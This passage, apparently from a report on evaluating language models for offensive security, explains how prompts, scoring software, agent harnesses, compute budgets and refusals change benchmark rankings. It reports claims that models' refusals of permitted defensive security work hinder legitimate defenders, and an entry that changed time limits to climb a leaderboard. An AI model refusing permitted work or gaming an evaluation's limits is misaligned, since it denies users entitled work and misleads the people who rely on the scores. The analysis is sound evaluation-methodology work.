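| Documented or default randomness (CyberMetric) | 40.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Exact match or first letter (RedSage-Bench) | 79.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Unreadable answers left out (CTI-Bench, CWE task) | 99.8 | not meaningful | under 5 | under 5 |
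| Likelihood or written answer (RedSage-Bench) | 40.9 | 2.8 for eight models | not measurable | not measurable |
| Credit for naming a related attacker (CTI-Bench) | 30.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

The last row comes from a task of only 50 questions, in which the model reads a report of an attack and names the group behind it. One scoring rule also gives credit for naming a group with known links to the right one. Better software can't settle whether it should, because people disagree about what counts as a useful answer. An analyst looking for a lead might accept the related group, but one who has to name the attacker publicly would not.

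### What happened to the ranks

Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models through one standard pipeline, keeping the questions and correct answers the same. Nine of the ten moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. GPT-5.4 was the exception, but only because the published SecEval ranks match its repaired score of 81.4%. The released pipeline gave it 0.3%, and with that score it would have moved nine ranks, from last to first, making the count ten out of ten.

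The ranking changed most on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions from a general knowledge test. The correlation between the rankings under the original and standard pipelines was −0.47, where 1 would mean no change. Under the original pipeline, security models took the top three places and GPT-5.4 came fifth. Under the standard one, all four security models fell by three to seven places, and Sonnet rose from sixth to first. A company that had bought a specialist model because of the original table would have been misled, at least about this kind of question.

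Prompt format and answer scoring matter less to buyers who are comparing only commercial APIs. Of the 35 moves of three ranks or more, only two involved an API model, and in both cases it was Sonnet. The next table gives the two models' scores under the original and the standard pipeline. Where a benchmark has several tasks, the score is the plain average of the tasks with comparable scales.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.4, original | GPT-5.4, standard | Sonnet 4.6, original | Sonnet 4.6, standard |
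|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 100 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| SecEval | 2,189 | 0.3 (repaired: 81.4) | 82.0 | 78.0 | 71.8 |
| SECURE | 2,502 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| CTI-Bench | 4,610 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 55.4 |
| AthenaBench | 8,100 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 76.8 | 75.3 |
| CyberMetric | 500 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.2 |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,000 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| SecBench | 661 | 84.6 | 87.7 | 85.2 | 89.7 |

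Once the token limit on SecEval is fixed, the order of the two models changes only on MMLU-CS. GPT-5.4 led there by four points before, and Sonnet led by three points after. With 100 questions, either lead could easily be chance. On several other benchmarks the two are less than a point apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that when the best models score this closely, the choice of prompt can matter as much as the gap between them.

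Rank shifts can also make a small change look large. Sonnet fell from second to seventh on SecEval, but third and seventh place in the new ranking are only 2.4 points apart. Its score did drop by 6.2 points, but the cause is unclear because several settings changed at once.

The choice of questions doesn't explain the moves. Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times, and each of the 35 large moves kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples. But they did not repeat the model runs, so their intervals don't include the variation between identical runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

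The standard pipeline also involves debatable choices. It uses GPT-5.4, one of the ten models being compared, to find and mark each answer. The researchers had Sonnet re-mark the stored answers of the other nine models. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4 gained only 0.22 points from marking itself. GPT-5.4 also judged 113 of 120 deliberately difficult cases correctly. The choice of judge probably matters little compared with the faults the pipeline fixed.

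### Are the models sensitive to prompts, or is the scoring too rigid?

The best-known figure on prompt format comes from Sclar and colleagues, who found in 2023 that formatting alone could change a model's score by up to 76 points on a set of general language tasks. They did not test any current commercial models.

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an even smaller change. Many benchmarks put a few worked examples before the question, and this study varied only the character between the examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. Scores on MMLU, the general test from which MMLU-CS comes, varied by 18 to 29 points for three small open models, and the choice of character could rank any of the three first. OpenAI's GPT-4o varied even more, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an "@".

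The range for GPT-4o overstates how much the choice of separator typically matters. Its mean score across the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark, which scored 36 points below the mean, accounts for more than half the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be a little under six points. A tester is unlikely to lose 45 points through the choice of separator, but even the smaller standard deviation is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models in a ranking.

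Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued slightly earlier, in *Flaw or Artifact?*, that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six general benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt, and scored the answers both by conventional rules, such as likelihood scoring, and with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of the open model Gemma-2's scores across the prompts was 28 points under likelihood scoring and 0.5 points under the judge. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

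A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rankings were about as stable under the conventional software (0.96) as under the judge. That software can match equal expressions that are written differently, which suggests that the problem is crude rules, not rule-based scoring in general.

In the same study, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The headline figure for that benchmark, 0.90, includes three commercial models, which probably raises the correlation because a wide gap in ability between two groups of models keeps part of the ranking fixed. Human markers also found that the prompt still affected which questions a model got right. Across all six benchmarks, 73% of the sampled questions had the same result under all 12 prompts, compared with only 52% on GPQA Diamond. A model's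 total score can stay stable even when its results on individual questions change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

There is also evidence that formatting affects the models themselves. Su and colleagues found that naming the separator in the prompt raised the MMLU score of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 14.2 points. They also found that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input, focused more on the relevant parts of the examples when the separator was good.

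For security benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues tried to separate the effect of changes in the models' responses from the effect of changes in answer extraction. They first applied the same extraction rule to the old and new responses, so only differences in the responses could change the ranking. Then they kept the new responses and changed only the extraction rule. On five of the eight benchmarks, changing the responses reordered the models more than changing the rule did. On AthenaBench, the correlation between rankings was 0.34 when the responses changed and 0.99 when only the rule changed. On SECURE, the rule mattered more, with a correlation of 0.58 when it changed and 0.80 when the responses changed. Rigid scoring is therefore only part of the explanation, although the differences in responses include cases where a bad setting had cut off or garbled the text.

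Wording alone seems to matter much less. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reworded each prompt once in *PentestEval*, a benchmark of 346 tasks from the stages of a simulated break-in, and kept the instructions and output format the same. Across 24 comparisons on three models, the scores changed by 0.032 on average, on scales from 0 to 1, and 19 of the 24 changed by no more than 0.03. The largest change was for GPT-3.5-Turbo, by far the oldest of the three, which found 25% of the known weaknesses instead of 41%. The order of the three models stayed the same on filtering weaknesses, choosing the next attack step and writing exploits that work.

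This result is only partly reassuring. The test used only one paraphrase per prompt, and the three models were so far apart on most tasks that a shift of three points could not have reordered them. The same shift could reorder two leading models separated by one or two points. But the test does separate wording from format, and the evidence as a whole suggests that testers should worry first about anything that changes where the answer appears or what form it takes.

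### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each?

Even when the pipeline has no faults, testers have to decide whether to give every model the same prompt and settings. An identical prompt can favour the model it happens to suit. Identical settings can also affect scores. The shared five-token limit on SecEval gave GPT-5.4 its 0.3% score, and the shared stop rule on RedSage-Bench gave Qwen3.6 a zero. Full uniformity isn't possible because each model has its own format for marking where a message begins and ends, which the audit's standard pipeline keeps.

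Changing the prompt changed the ranking of models in a benchmark by Yang and colleagues. In one stage, the model ranks a target's known weaknesses by how useful they would be for the next step of the attack. It is scored on how closely it agrees with human experts, with 1 for perfect agreement. With a plain prompt, Alibaba's Qwen-Max led the nine models with 0.34, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 0.32. Yang and colleagues then told every model to reason through a fixed series of steps. DeepSeek-R1 rose to 0.55, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 both rose from 0.28 to 0.48, and Qwen-Max fell to fourth place with 0.27.

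Each comparison used one prompt for all models, and the two prompts produced different winners. If models are ranked by the better of their two scores, DeepSeek-R1 leads with 0.55 and Qwen-Max is fourth with 0.34. Yang and colleagues conclude that stronger models gain more from the step-by-step prompt, but Qwen-Max scored highest with the plain prompt and its score fell the most with the step-by-step one. A tester could not easily have predicted which models the step-by-step prompt would help.

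The prompt had a similar influence in the audit. Berriche and colleagues gave all ten models the same AthenaBench questions about attack techniques in three ways: with no examples, with four examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. Every model's score changed with the prompt. The median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 7 points, and the largest was 40. This is partly because the scoring software reads only the last line, so a model could identify the right techniques in its reasoning but lose the marks by leaving them out of that line.

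If s(m, p) is the score of model m with prompt p, testers can report at least three different quantities:

- s(m, p₀), the score with one fixed prompt p₀;
- the maximum of s(m, p) over the prompts they tried;
- the average of s(m, p) over a range of reasonable prompts.

A company needs the fixed-prompt score if it plans to swap a new model into an existing product without rewriting anything. In that case p₀ should be the company's own prompt, since a benchmark's prompt may suit a different model. The maximum estimates what a model can do when someone tunes the prompt. Like pass@k, it suits judgements about misuse, since a test with a single poor prompt could make a dangerous model look safe. The average is closest to what staff get when they type their own questions without tuning them.

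A model's best score across several prompts tends to be too high because it is partly luck, as is the score of the top model in a table. Suppose that 12 prompts are equally good for a model and that each measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of three points. The best of the 12 scores will then be about 1.63 × 3, or 4.9 points, too high on average. A tester who tries 12 prompts on one model and two on its rival gives the first an advantage of about three points from noise alone. Developers who publish comparisons with their competitors could easily do this, even unintentionally. Testers can correct for it by giving every model the same number of tuning attempts, choosing its prompt on one set of items, and reporting the score on another.

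Tuning also costs money on a paid API. One DeepsecBench run of Claude Opus 5 cost Vercel about $128, so a full run with each of 12 prompts would cost about $1,500 for that model alone. A tester can estimate the average over the 12 prompts for no more than the cost of an ordinary run by assigning one prompt at random to each item and using the same assignment for every model. This estimate is slightly noisier than one from running every prompt on every item, but the ranking does not depend on any single prompt.

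## Does the score belong to the model or to the agent software around it?

In an agent test, a model may respond a hundred times before it finishes an item, and the agent software around it, called the harness, controls what the model reads before each response. In the latest results from Wiz, which tests models in several harnesses, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 59.3% on first attempts inside Claude Code and 42.0% inside ADK React, a simple loop with a single command-line tool. Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.2% in ADK React and 77.0% in Antigravity, Google's own agent.

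### What a harness adds

The simplest harness runs each command the model writes, adds the output to the conversation, and calls the model again until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

Most harnesses do more than this. Claude Code has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Some harnesses also manage memory, because a long task can produce more text than a model can read at once. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) had their harness replace older material with a summary when the model's context window was 90% full, and they allowed three submissions per challenge. Harnesses also handle errors differently. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of software repairs, compares a minimal harness that stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds with two that have no such limit.

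These additions help most where a model is weak. Extra memory, for example, may help a model that loses track of long tasks a lot, but it adds little for one that already keeps good notes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) varied how much of the work the harness did. The models tied when the harness carried out every critical step, and their scores spread out when they had to do everything themselves. However, the weakest models sometimes failed in that second setup only because they couldn't copy out the final records. A harness can therefore hide real differences between models, or add differences that have little to do with the skill being tested.

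The time limit probably explains part of Claude Sonnet 5's drop in Wiz's test. The model scored about the same on API security in both harnesses, but its score on web challenges fell from 67.8% in Claude Code to 29.9% in ADK React. Wiz stops every run after 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). Based on Wiz's figures for time per solved challenge, Sonnet 5's runs averaged roughly 12 minutes in ADK React and under seven in Claude Code, so more of the ADK React runs probably hit the limit.

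### Booz Allen's ranking without a harness

The consulting firm Booz Allen tried to measure models without this software. For Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), published on 2 September, 18 models each controlled an attacking machine and issued one command at a time, with no tool menu or supporting software. The firm repeated each test and combined two scores into its Cyber Weapon Index:

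CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2.

The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The two programs were a small one with a planted flaw and a large library with a real one. The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far a model gets through a seven-stage intrusion into a test network, with and without a valid login at the start. Booz Allen took the results from network and security logs, so a model got no credit for merely claiming success.

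| Rank | Model | VRS | KCAS | CWI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 |
| 18 | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | 4 |

The report also describes a test in which Claude Sonnet, with an attack harness, "rivaled" Claude Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* presented this as closing a 67-point gap. Booz Allen published no score for that test, and the formula makes the 67 points doubtful. Sonnet 5 had a VRS of zero, so if the harness helped only with the intrusion, matching Mythos's KCAS of 86 would have raised Sonnet's index only to 43, and a perfect KCAS only to 50. The claim that Sonnet rivaled Mythos is probably about the intrusion half of the index, since the surrounding passage discusses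 network takeovers.

Booz Allen also gave no result for Mythos with the same harness, so readers can't tell whether the harness would erase Mythos's lead or raise both models' scores. The finding does show that a low score for a model tested on its own is weak evidence that an attacker could do little with it. It doesn't establish that the harness matters more than the model, although Booz Allen suggests that it can.

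Booz Allen added new models on 9 September in an addendum that it says replaces the original ranking where noted. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) reads the revised charts as showing that GPT-6 Astra had joined Mythos in reliably taking full control of the network, while three other models did so occasionally. By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 first, GPT-6.1 Sol fourth and a model called Ember-1 fifth. The firm still tests models without supporting software, even though its report recommends evaluating the whole system.

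Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results, which help to sell Guile, the product for disrupting autonomous attacks that it released together with the index. The Next Web points out that nobody has independently verified the firm's claim that its countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95%. Sanabria's main complaint is that the index leaves out what the attacks cost.

### How much of the variation comes from the harness?

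Wiz's grid of 57 harness-model pairings allows a rough estimate of how much the harness affects the score. The 25 pairings in Claude Code average 59.7%, and the 21 in ADK React average 55.0%. This difference accounts for only about 6% of the variance among the 46 scores. The two groups don't contain exactly the same models, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

This 6% includes only the advantage a harness gives to models in general. It leaves out how a harness suits some models better than others, which can matter more for a ranking. Claude Sonnet 5's score differed by 17.3 points between two harnesses and Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.2, although the two pairs had only one harness in common. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, published at the launch of an earlier version of the grid, described attacking skill as "jointly determined" by model and agent.

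In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested a single model in five harnesses on 33 CTF challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark. They report that the model solved from 7 to 15 challenges, depending on the harness.

| Harness | Solved, of 33 | Total cost | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 | $341 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 | $114 |
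| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 | $97 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 | $128 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 | $104 |

Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which built the model and two of the harnesses, CAI and GCAI. This doesn't seem to have helped those harnesses, which finished at or near the bottom. CAI stopped each run at $10 or 100 turns, so its low score may come partly from a smaller budget. Four of the harnesses together solved 17 challenges, two more than the best one alone. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that a combination works best, and they sell a system based on that idea. But each harness ran each challenge only once, and the best harness might also have solved two more with a few extra attempts.

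Tests outside security give very different estimates of the harness effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. But one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a much larger effect on a test of general assistant tasks, where the choice of harness changed one Claude model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. On the harder tasks, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured harnesses, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The problem may therefore persist as models improve.

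The most relevant measure for a ranking is how well models keep their order when the harness changes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated this agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing research results. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the lower one is 0.004 to 0.58), but their intervals don't overlap. Agreement on a security benchmark could fall anywhere in this range, so it would need to be measured separately.

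### One harness for all, or each provider's own?

BB Arena runs every model in the same neutral harness. The argument for this design is that a gap between two models' scores cannot then come from differences in software. The design also suits a company that plans to build its own agent and needs to choose a model for it.

The argument against using the same harness for every model is that it may suit some models better than others, as an identical prompt may. Providers develop their models and agents side by side, so a neutral harness may leave out tools that a model uses well. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a software benchmark in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. An underestimate of this size is dangerous for a government that wants to know what attackers could do, because attackers can choose whichever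 harness works best.

Testing each model in its provider's own agent is closer to testing what customers buy. A security team choosing between two subscriptions doesn't need to know whether one is better because of its model or its software. But this approach makes it harder to compare the models themselves. Wiz publishes results for Codex only with OpenAI models and for Antigravity only with Google models, so a high score in either could come from the model, the agent software or the way the two work together.

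A grid can separate these effects if enough models run in enough of the same harnesses, but this takes many runs. Wiz now has 327 challenges and runs each pairing three times on each, which comes to about 56,000 runs for 57 pairings. Testing each model only in one neutral harness and in its provider's own would take fewer. ARC Prize may report two conditions for its latest reasoning test, including a minimal harness that favours no provider. If a model leads in both conditions, the lead is unlikely to come from one piece of software. If the order changes, a buyer should go by the results from the harness it will use.

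### Tokens, time, effort and machines

Even in the same harness, a model's score depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK AI Security Institute, included 71 CTF challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times the 2.5 million behind the institute's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were told whether each submission was correct and could keep trying. Larger budgets raised scores substantially, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. A small fixed budget can therefore hide progress between model generations.

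McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve instead of a single score. The curve shows the share of items the model solved within each budget. If two models' curves cross, their ranking depends on the budget.

More tokens don't always help, even when a model runs out of them. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found that one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. But its success rate on Cybench barely changed when the testers simulated a range of smaller limits, which suggests that the model was using its tokens without making progress.

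Kassianik and colleagues set limits in dollars and found that how much a larger budget helped depended on the task. On Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of challenges within $0.80 each and 86.4% within $2.10. They got the 76.1% figure from the same runs by counting only the solves that cost no more than $0.80. This is fair here because the agents didn't know their budget, so they couldn't have adapted to a smaller one.

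The models also had to answer questions about recorded intrusions by searching system logs. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek made 4,450 at the lower limit. In this kind of work, choosing the right searches seems to matter more than running many of them. GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% at its default effort setting and 81.4% at high effort, which cost 14% more.

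A time limit also makes the speed of the provider's servers part of the score. On BB Arena, 14 of the 20 ranked models averaged between 23 and 26 minutes per lab, which suggests that many runs ended at a time limit. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 26 tokens a second and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 146, so DeepSeek could do far more in the same time. Including this difference makes the score more useful to buyers who need fast answers, but it also makes the score a poor measure of what Kimi could do with more time.

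Time limits can also determine which agent ranks first. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025), which ranks agents on command-line tasks, found that an entry apparently in line for first place had changed the permitted time limits.

Memory and processing power also affect the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same model and harness on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks with six levels of machine resources. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limit than when the recommended limit was strictly enforced. Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented crashes, and the change in score was within the noise. Beyond that, the agent could use approaches that had previously run out of memory, such as installing large software packages.

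The effect of extra memory varies with the task. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their machine settings. This advice comes from coding tests, but it probably also applies to security agents that compile large programs or run many test inputs.

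### What a solved item costs

On BB Arena, Claude Opus 5 solved 22 labs for $923 (about $42 per solved lab), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 for $33.42 (about $1.59 each). DeepSeek used 4.66 billion tokens, more than six times as many as Opus, but its tokens were much cheaper. Opus would therefore have the advantage under an equal token limit, and DeepSeek under an equal dollar limit. For the price of one Opus run, a tester could run DeepSeek on all 100 labs about 27 times, and the repeated attempts might solve more labs.

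The lowest cost per solve can also be misleading. Hy4 Flash had the lowest on BB Arena, $1.24, but solved only nine labs. If a company needs to find a flaw that Hy4 Flash misses every time, the low price doesn't help. The cost of each additional solve after the cheap model has finished is more useful, but calculating it requires knowing which labs each model solved.

Failed attempts can account for much of the cost. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful run with the same model and harness. The harness also affected cost more than it affected success. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

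The choice is harder when the more expensive model also scores higher. In the November table from Vals AI, a model listed as Wonder led with 80.36% at $3.66 per test, and GPT-6 Sol followed with 77.98% at $1.34. Wonder scored 2.4 points higher but cost 2.7 times as much, which may be worthwhile for a critical system but not for a routine scan.

### Scores from a company's own harness

Model providers and security vendors often publish scores from harnesses they tuned themselves. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that such scores for Claude and Gemini models on coding tasks were 2 to 4% higher than the best results from open harnesses. It attributes the difference to choices such as prompt design, selection among candidate answers and computing budget. An independent tester may therefore get a lower score even if neither side made a mistake.

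The gap can be larger when a vendor enters a whole product. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* reports a score of 97%, compared with 84.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. TrendAI reproduced about 1,460 of CyberGym's 1,507 known vulnerabilities. The count itself is credible because the benchmark uses a strict crash test that compares the vulnerable and repaired programs.

The comparison with single models is less informative. TrendAI's system combines older automated methods with seven models from four providers, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main one. It also stores what worked on earlier tasks and reuses it on related ones. This store holds more than 15,500 inputs that have triggered flaws. TrendAI developed the system over 60 rounds. The 97% therefore appears to be the total after many rounds of work, not a pass@1 score on unfamiliar tasks. TrendAI puts the AI fees at about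 $6,000, or roughly $4 per solved task, but this excludes the engineers' time and the more than 20 years of vulnerability research that went into the store.

Such a memory would help a defender who scans the same software year after year, so the design makes sense for a product. But the score is a poor predictor of how the system would perform on a codebase it has never scanned.

TrendAI argues that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50. To support this, it would have to show how Opus 4.6 performs on the same tasks in a plain harness. The benchmark's history also suggests that models matter more than TrendAI claims. When *CyberGym* first appeared, the best pairings of agent and model solved about 20% of its tasks. The security company depthfirst later reported in *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* that its system had raised the best result from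 about 28% to 53%. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported 50%, nearly matching depthfirst's result with a single new model. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored more than 30 points above depthfirst's system, though better harnesses at the providers may account for some of that rise.

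## How should a refusal count?

Providers set different permissions for different customers, so the same model in the same harness can complete a task for one company and refuse it for another. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user who wants to test a fix for a published flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and asks for a working exploit. On an ordinary account, either a filter replaces the answer with a warning about cybersecurity risk, or GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. On an account OpenAI has approved for defensive work, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on.

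### Why providers restrict security work

The same security request can serve defence or attack, and its wording often doesn't reveal which. A scan for weaknesses, for example, may be the first step of a repair or of a break-in. Refusals are rarely a problem in mathematics benchmarks, because solving an equation is harmless.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests weighing five properties of a request: how much it contributes to an attack, how risky that attack is, how much it helps defenders, how often legitimate users need it, and how technically complex it is. A request to write an exploit can rate highly for both harm and benefit, so two sensible providers may well disagree about whether to refuse it.

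Providers enforce that line in three main ways: they train models to decline some requests, run separate filters that can block a request or an answer, and give more access to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI describes a layered approach of this kind in *Strengthening cyber resilience* and concedes that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". In April 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* that OpenAI was putting less weight on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them.

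Restrictions still get in the way of legitimate work. Many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's research arm Talos, argues that attackers can mostly pick a model that doesn't refuse them, while defenders who depend on cloud APIs lose time with every refusal.

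### Inability, unwillingness or a blocked account

A low score can mean that the model couldn't do the tasks, that it declined them, or that a filter blocked them on the tester's account. Filter blocks are probably the easiest to count, at least where the provider sends a fixed warning. A model's own refusal can look like an ordinary failure. For example, if GPT-5.5 writes a version scanner when the task asks for an exploit, a grader that only checks whether the exploit works will mark the answer wrong. A person or another model has to read the transcript to find the refusal.

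BB Arena's table may contain such a case. GPT-6 Sol solved only five labs, with no recorded refusals, and spent an average of 5.9 minutes on each lab, while most ranked models spent 23 to 26. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 12. Yet GPT-6 Sol came second in Vals AI's November table, where models repair code. The refusal count doesn't show whether GPT-6 Sol is weak at attacking systems whose source code it can't see or gives up early for reasons that BB Arena doesn't classify as refusals.

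The same model can also refuse in one test and not in another. Grok 4.7 solved 18 labs on BB Arena without refusing. But in the October update of its Cyber Weapon Index, Booz Allen lists Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 as having refused attack requests where the firm had no privileged account or the provider didn't offer one. BB Arena uses practice web applications and services, while Booz Allen asks models to take over a company network. The testers' permissions may differ too. A refusal rate, like a score, applies to a particular configuration and set of tasks.

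For its September report, Booz Allen made a closer comparison by giving an attack task that required stealth to OpenAI's general model and to its security-tuned counterpart. The general model refused, and the security-tuned one carried out the task. As Booz Allen concludes, safeguards are not a fixed property of a model. A tester who had run only the general model would not have learned whether it could do the task.

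### One set of results, several winners

Suppose two models attempt a benchmark of 100 items. Model A refuses 20 and solves 24 of the other 80. Model B refuses none and solves 26. If refusals count as failures, Model B ranks higher, with 26% against 24%. If refused items are excluded from each model's score, Model A ranks higher, with 30% against 26%.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
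| A refusal is a failure | 24% | 26% | B |
| Only attempted items count | 30% | 26% | A |
| More than 10 refusals means no rank | unranked | 26% | B, unopposed |
| Report the range that A could have reached | 24% to 44% | 26% | undecided |

The range in the last row follows from a simple formula. Let S be the number of items a model solved, R the number it refused, n the total, and q the share of the refused items that it would have solved if it had tried. Its score without refusals would be

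(S + qR) / n.

Nobody knows q, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so A's score would lie between 24% and 44%. The other rules either imply a value for q or don't use one. Counting refusals as failures is equivalent to setting q = 0, and counting only attempted items is equivalent to setting q = 0.30, A's success rate on those items.

A overtakes B if q is above 0.10, which means solving at least three of the 20 refused items. A solved 30% of the rest, but its rate on the refused items may be lower because models don't refuse at random. Items that closely resemble real attacks are more likely to trigger a refusal, and they may also be harder, because a working exploit takes more steps than a report of a flaw. In that case, counting only attempted items overstates A's ability. In an extreme case, a model that attempted ten easy items, solved nine and refused the other 90 would score 90%.

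B's results on the individual items can improve the guess. A fair comparison of skill uses only the 80 items that both models attempted. A leads on those only if B solved 23 or fewer of them, which would mean that at least three of B's 26 solves came from the 20 items A refused. If B instead solved 25 of the shared items and one of the refused items, it leads on the shared items too, and the refused items were probably hard. Both cases produce the same totals and refusal count, so telling them apart requires the item-level results.

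A larger test doesn't narrow the range caused by refusals either. That range is as wide as the share of items refused, R/n, so if A keeps refusing a fifth of the items, it stays 20 points wide however many items the tester adds. More items would shrink the 95% interval due to chance, which is about plus or minus 12 points for the two-point gap between A and B.

### What the published tables do

Vals AI counts refusals as failures. BB Arena does too, but it doesn't rank a configuration if refusals stopped it in more than 10 of the 100 labs. This left 11 of the 31 configurations it tested unranked. It publishes the refusals on a separate board. Vercel had already made a similar choice when it left Fable 5 out of its July table.

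Exclusion keeps readers from mistaking a cautious model for an incapable one, but it limits the ranking to models that hardly ever refuse. Of the 20 ranked configurations, 19 had no refusals. The ranking includes no Google models, neither of the GPT-6 Astra models, and no models from Anthropic's Fable line. Some of these may be among the 11 excluded configurations, or BB Arena may not have tested them. Claude Opus 5 is therefore the best attacker among the ranked configurations, but not necessarily the best available.

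The limit of 10 also allows refusals to change the order considerably. A configuration that refused 10 labs and solved 15 would still be ranked, in fifth place. Without refusals it could have solved up to 25, enough for first place. The only refusal in the actual ranking was by GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 12 labs, as did two other models, and ranks sixth on the tie-break. Solving the lab it refused would have moved it up to fifth.

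Missing results distort a table most when the strongest models are missing. This has probably happened in Sec-ACE, an open benchmark of attack, defence and repair tasks that Cisco released on 2 December. Yang and Karbasi (2026) report that 10 of its 28 models have no offensive results, eight of them because the providers refused the tasks or don't serve them. Those 10 models have seven of the eight best defence scores.

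If the 10 had been a random draw from the 28, the chance of their holding at least seven of the top eight places would be

[C(10,7) × C(18,1) + C(10,8)] / C(28,8) = 2,205 / 3,108,105,

or about 1 in 1,400. The calculation treats the models as independent, and models from the same provider are not, so the real odds are less extreme. The pattern is still hard to dismiss. If skill at defence goes with skill at attack even loosely, the offensive table lacks most of the strongest attackers. Yang and Karbasi also report that no model solves more than 79% of the CTF challenges, and that ceiling can only describe the models that were allowed to try.

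Booz Allen marks the affected models with an asterisk. Models that refuse attacks can still earn the vulnerability-research half of its index, but averaging the two halves makes the result sensitive to refusals. Suppose a model scores 40 for vulnerability research and, on a privileged account, 60 for intrusion. Its index would be 50. If it instead refused every attack and the tester entered a zero, its index would be 20, even though its skill was the same. The tester could infer from the refusals only that the index would lie between 20 and 70 without them.

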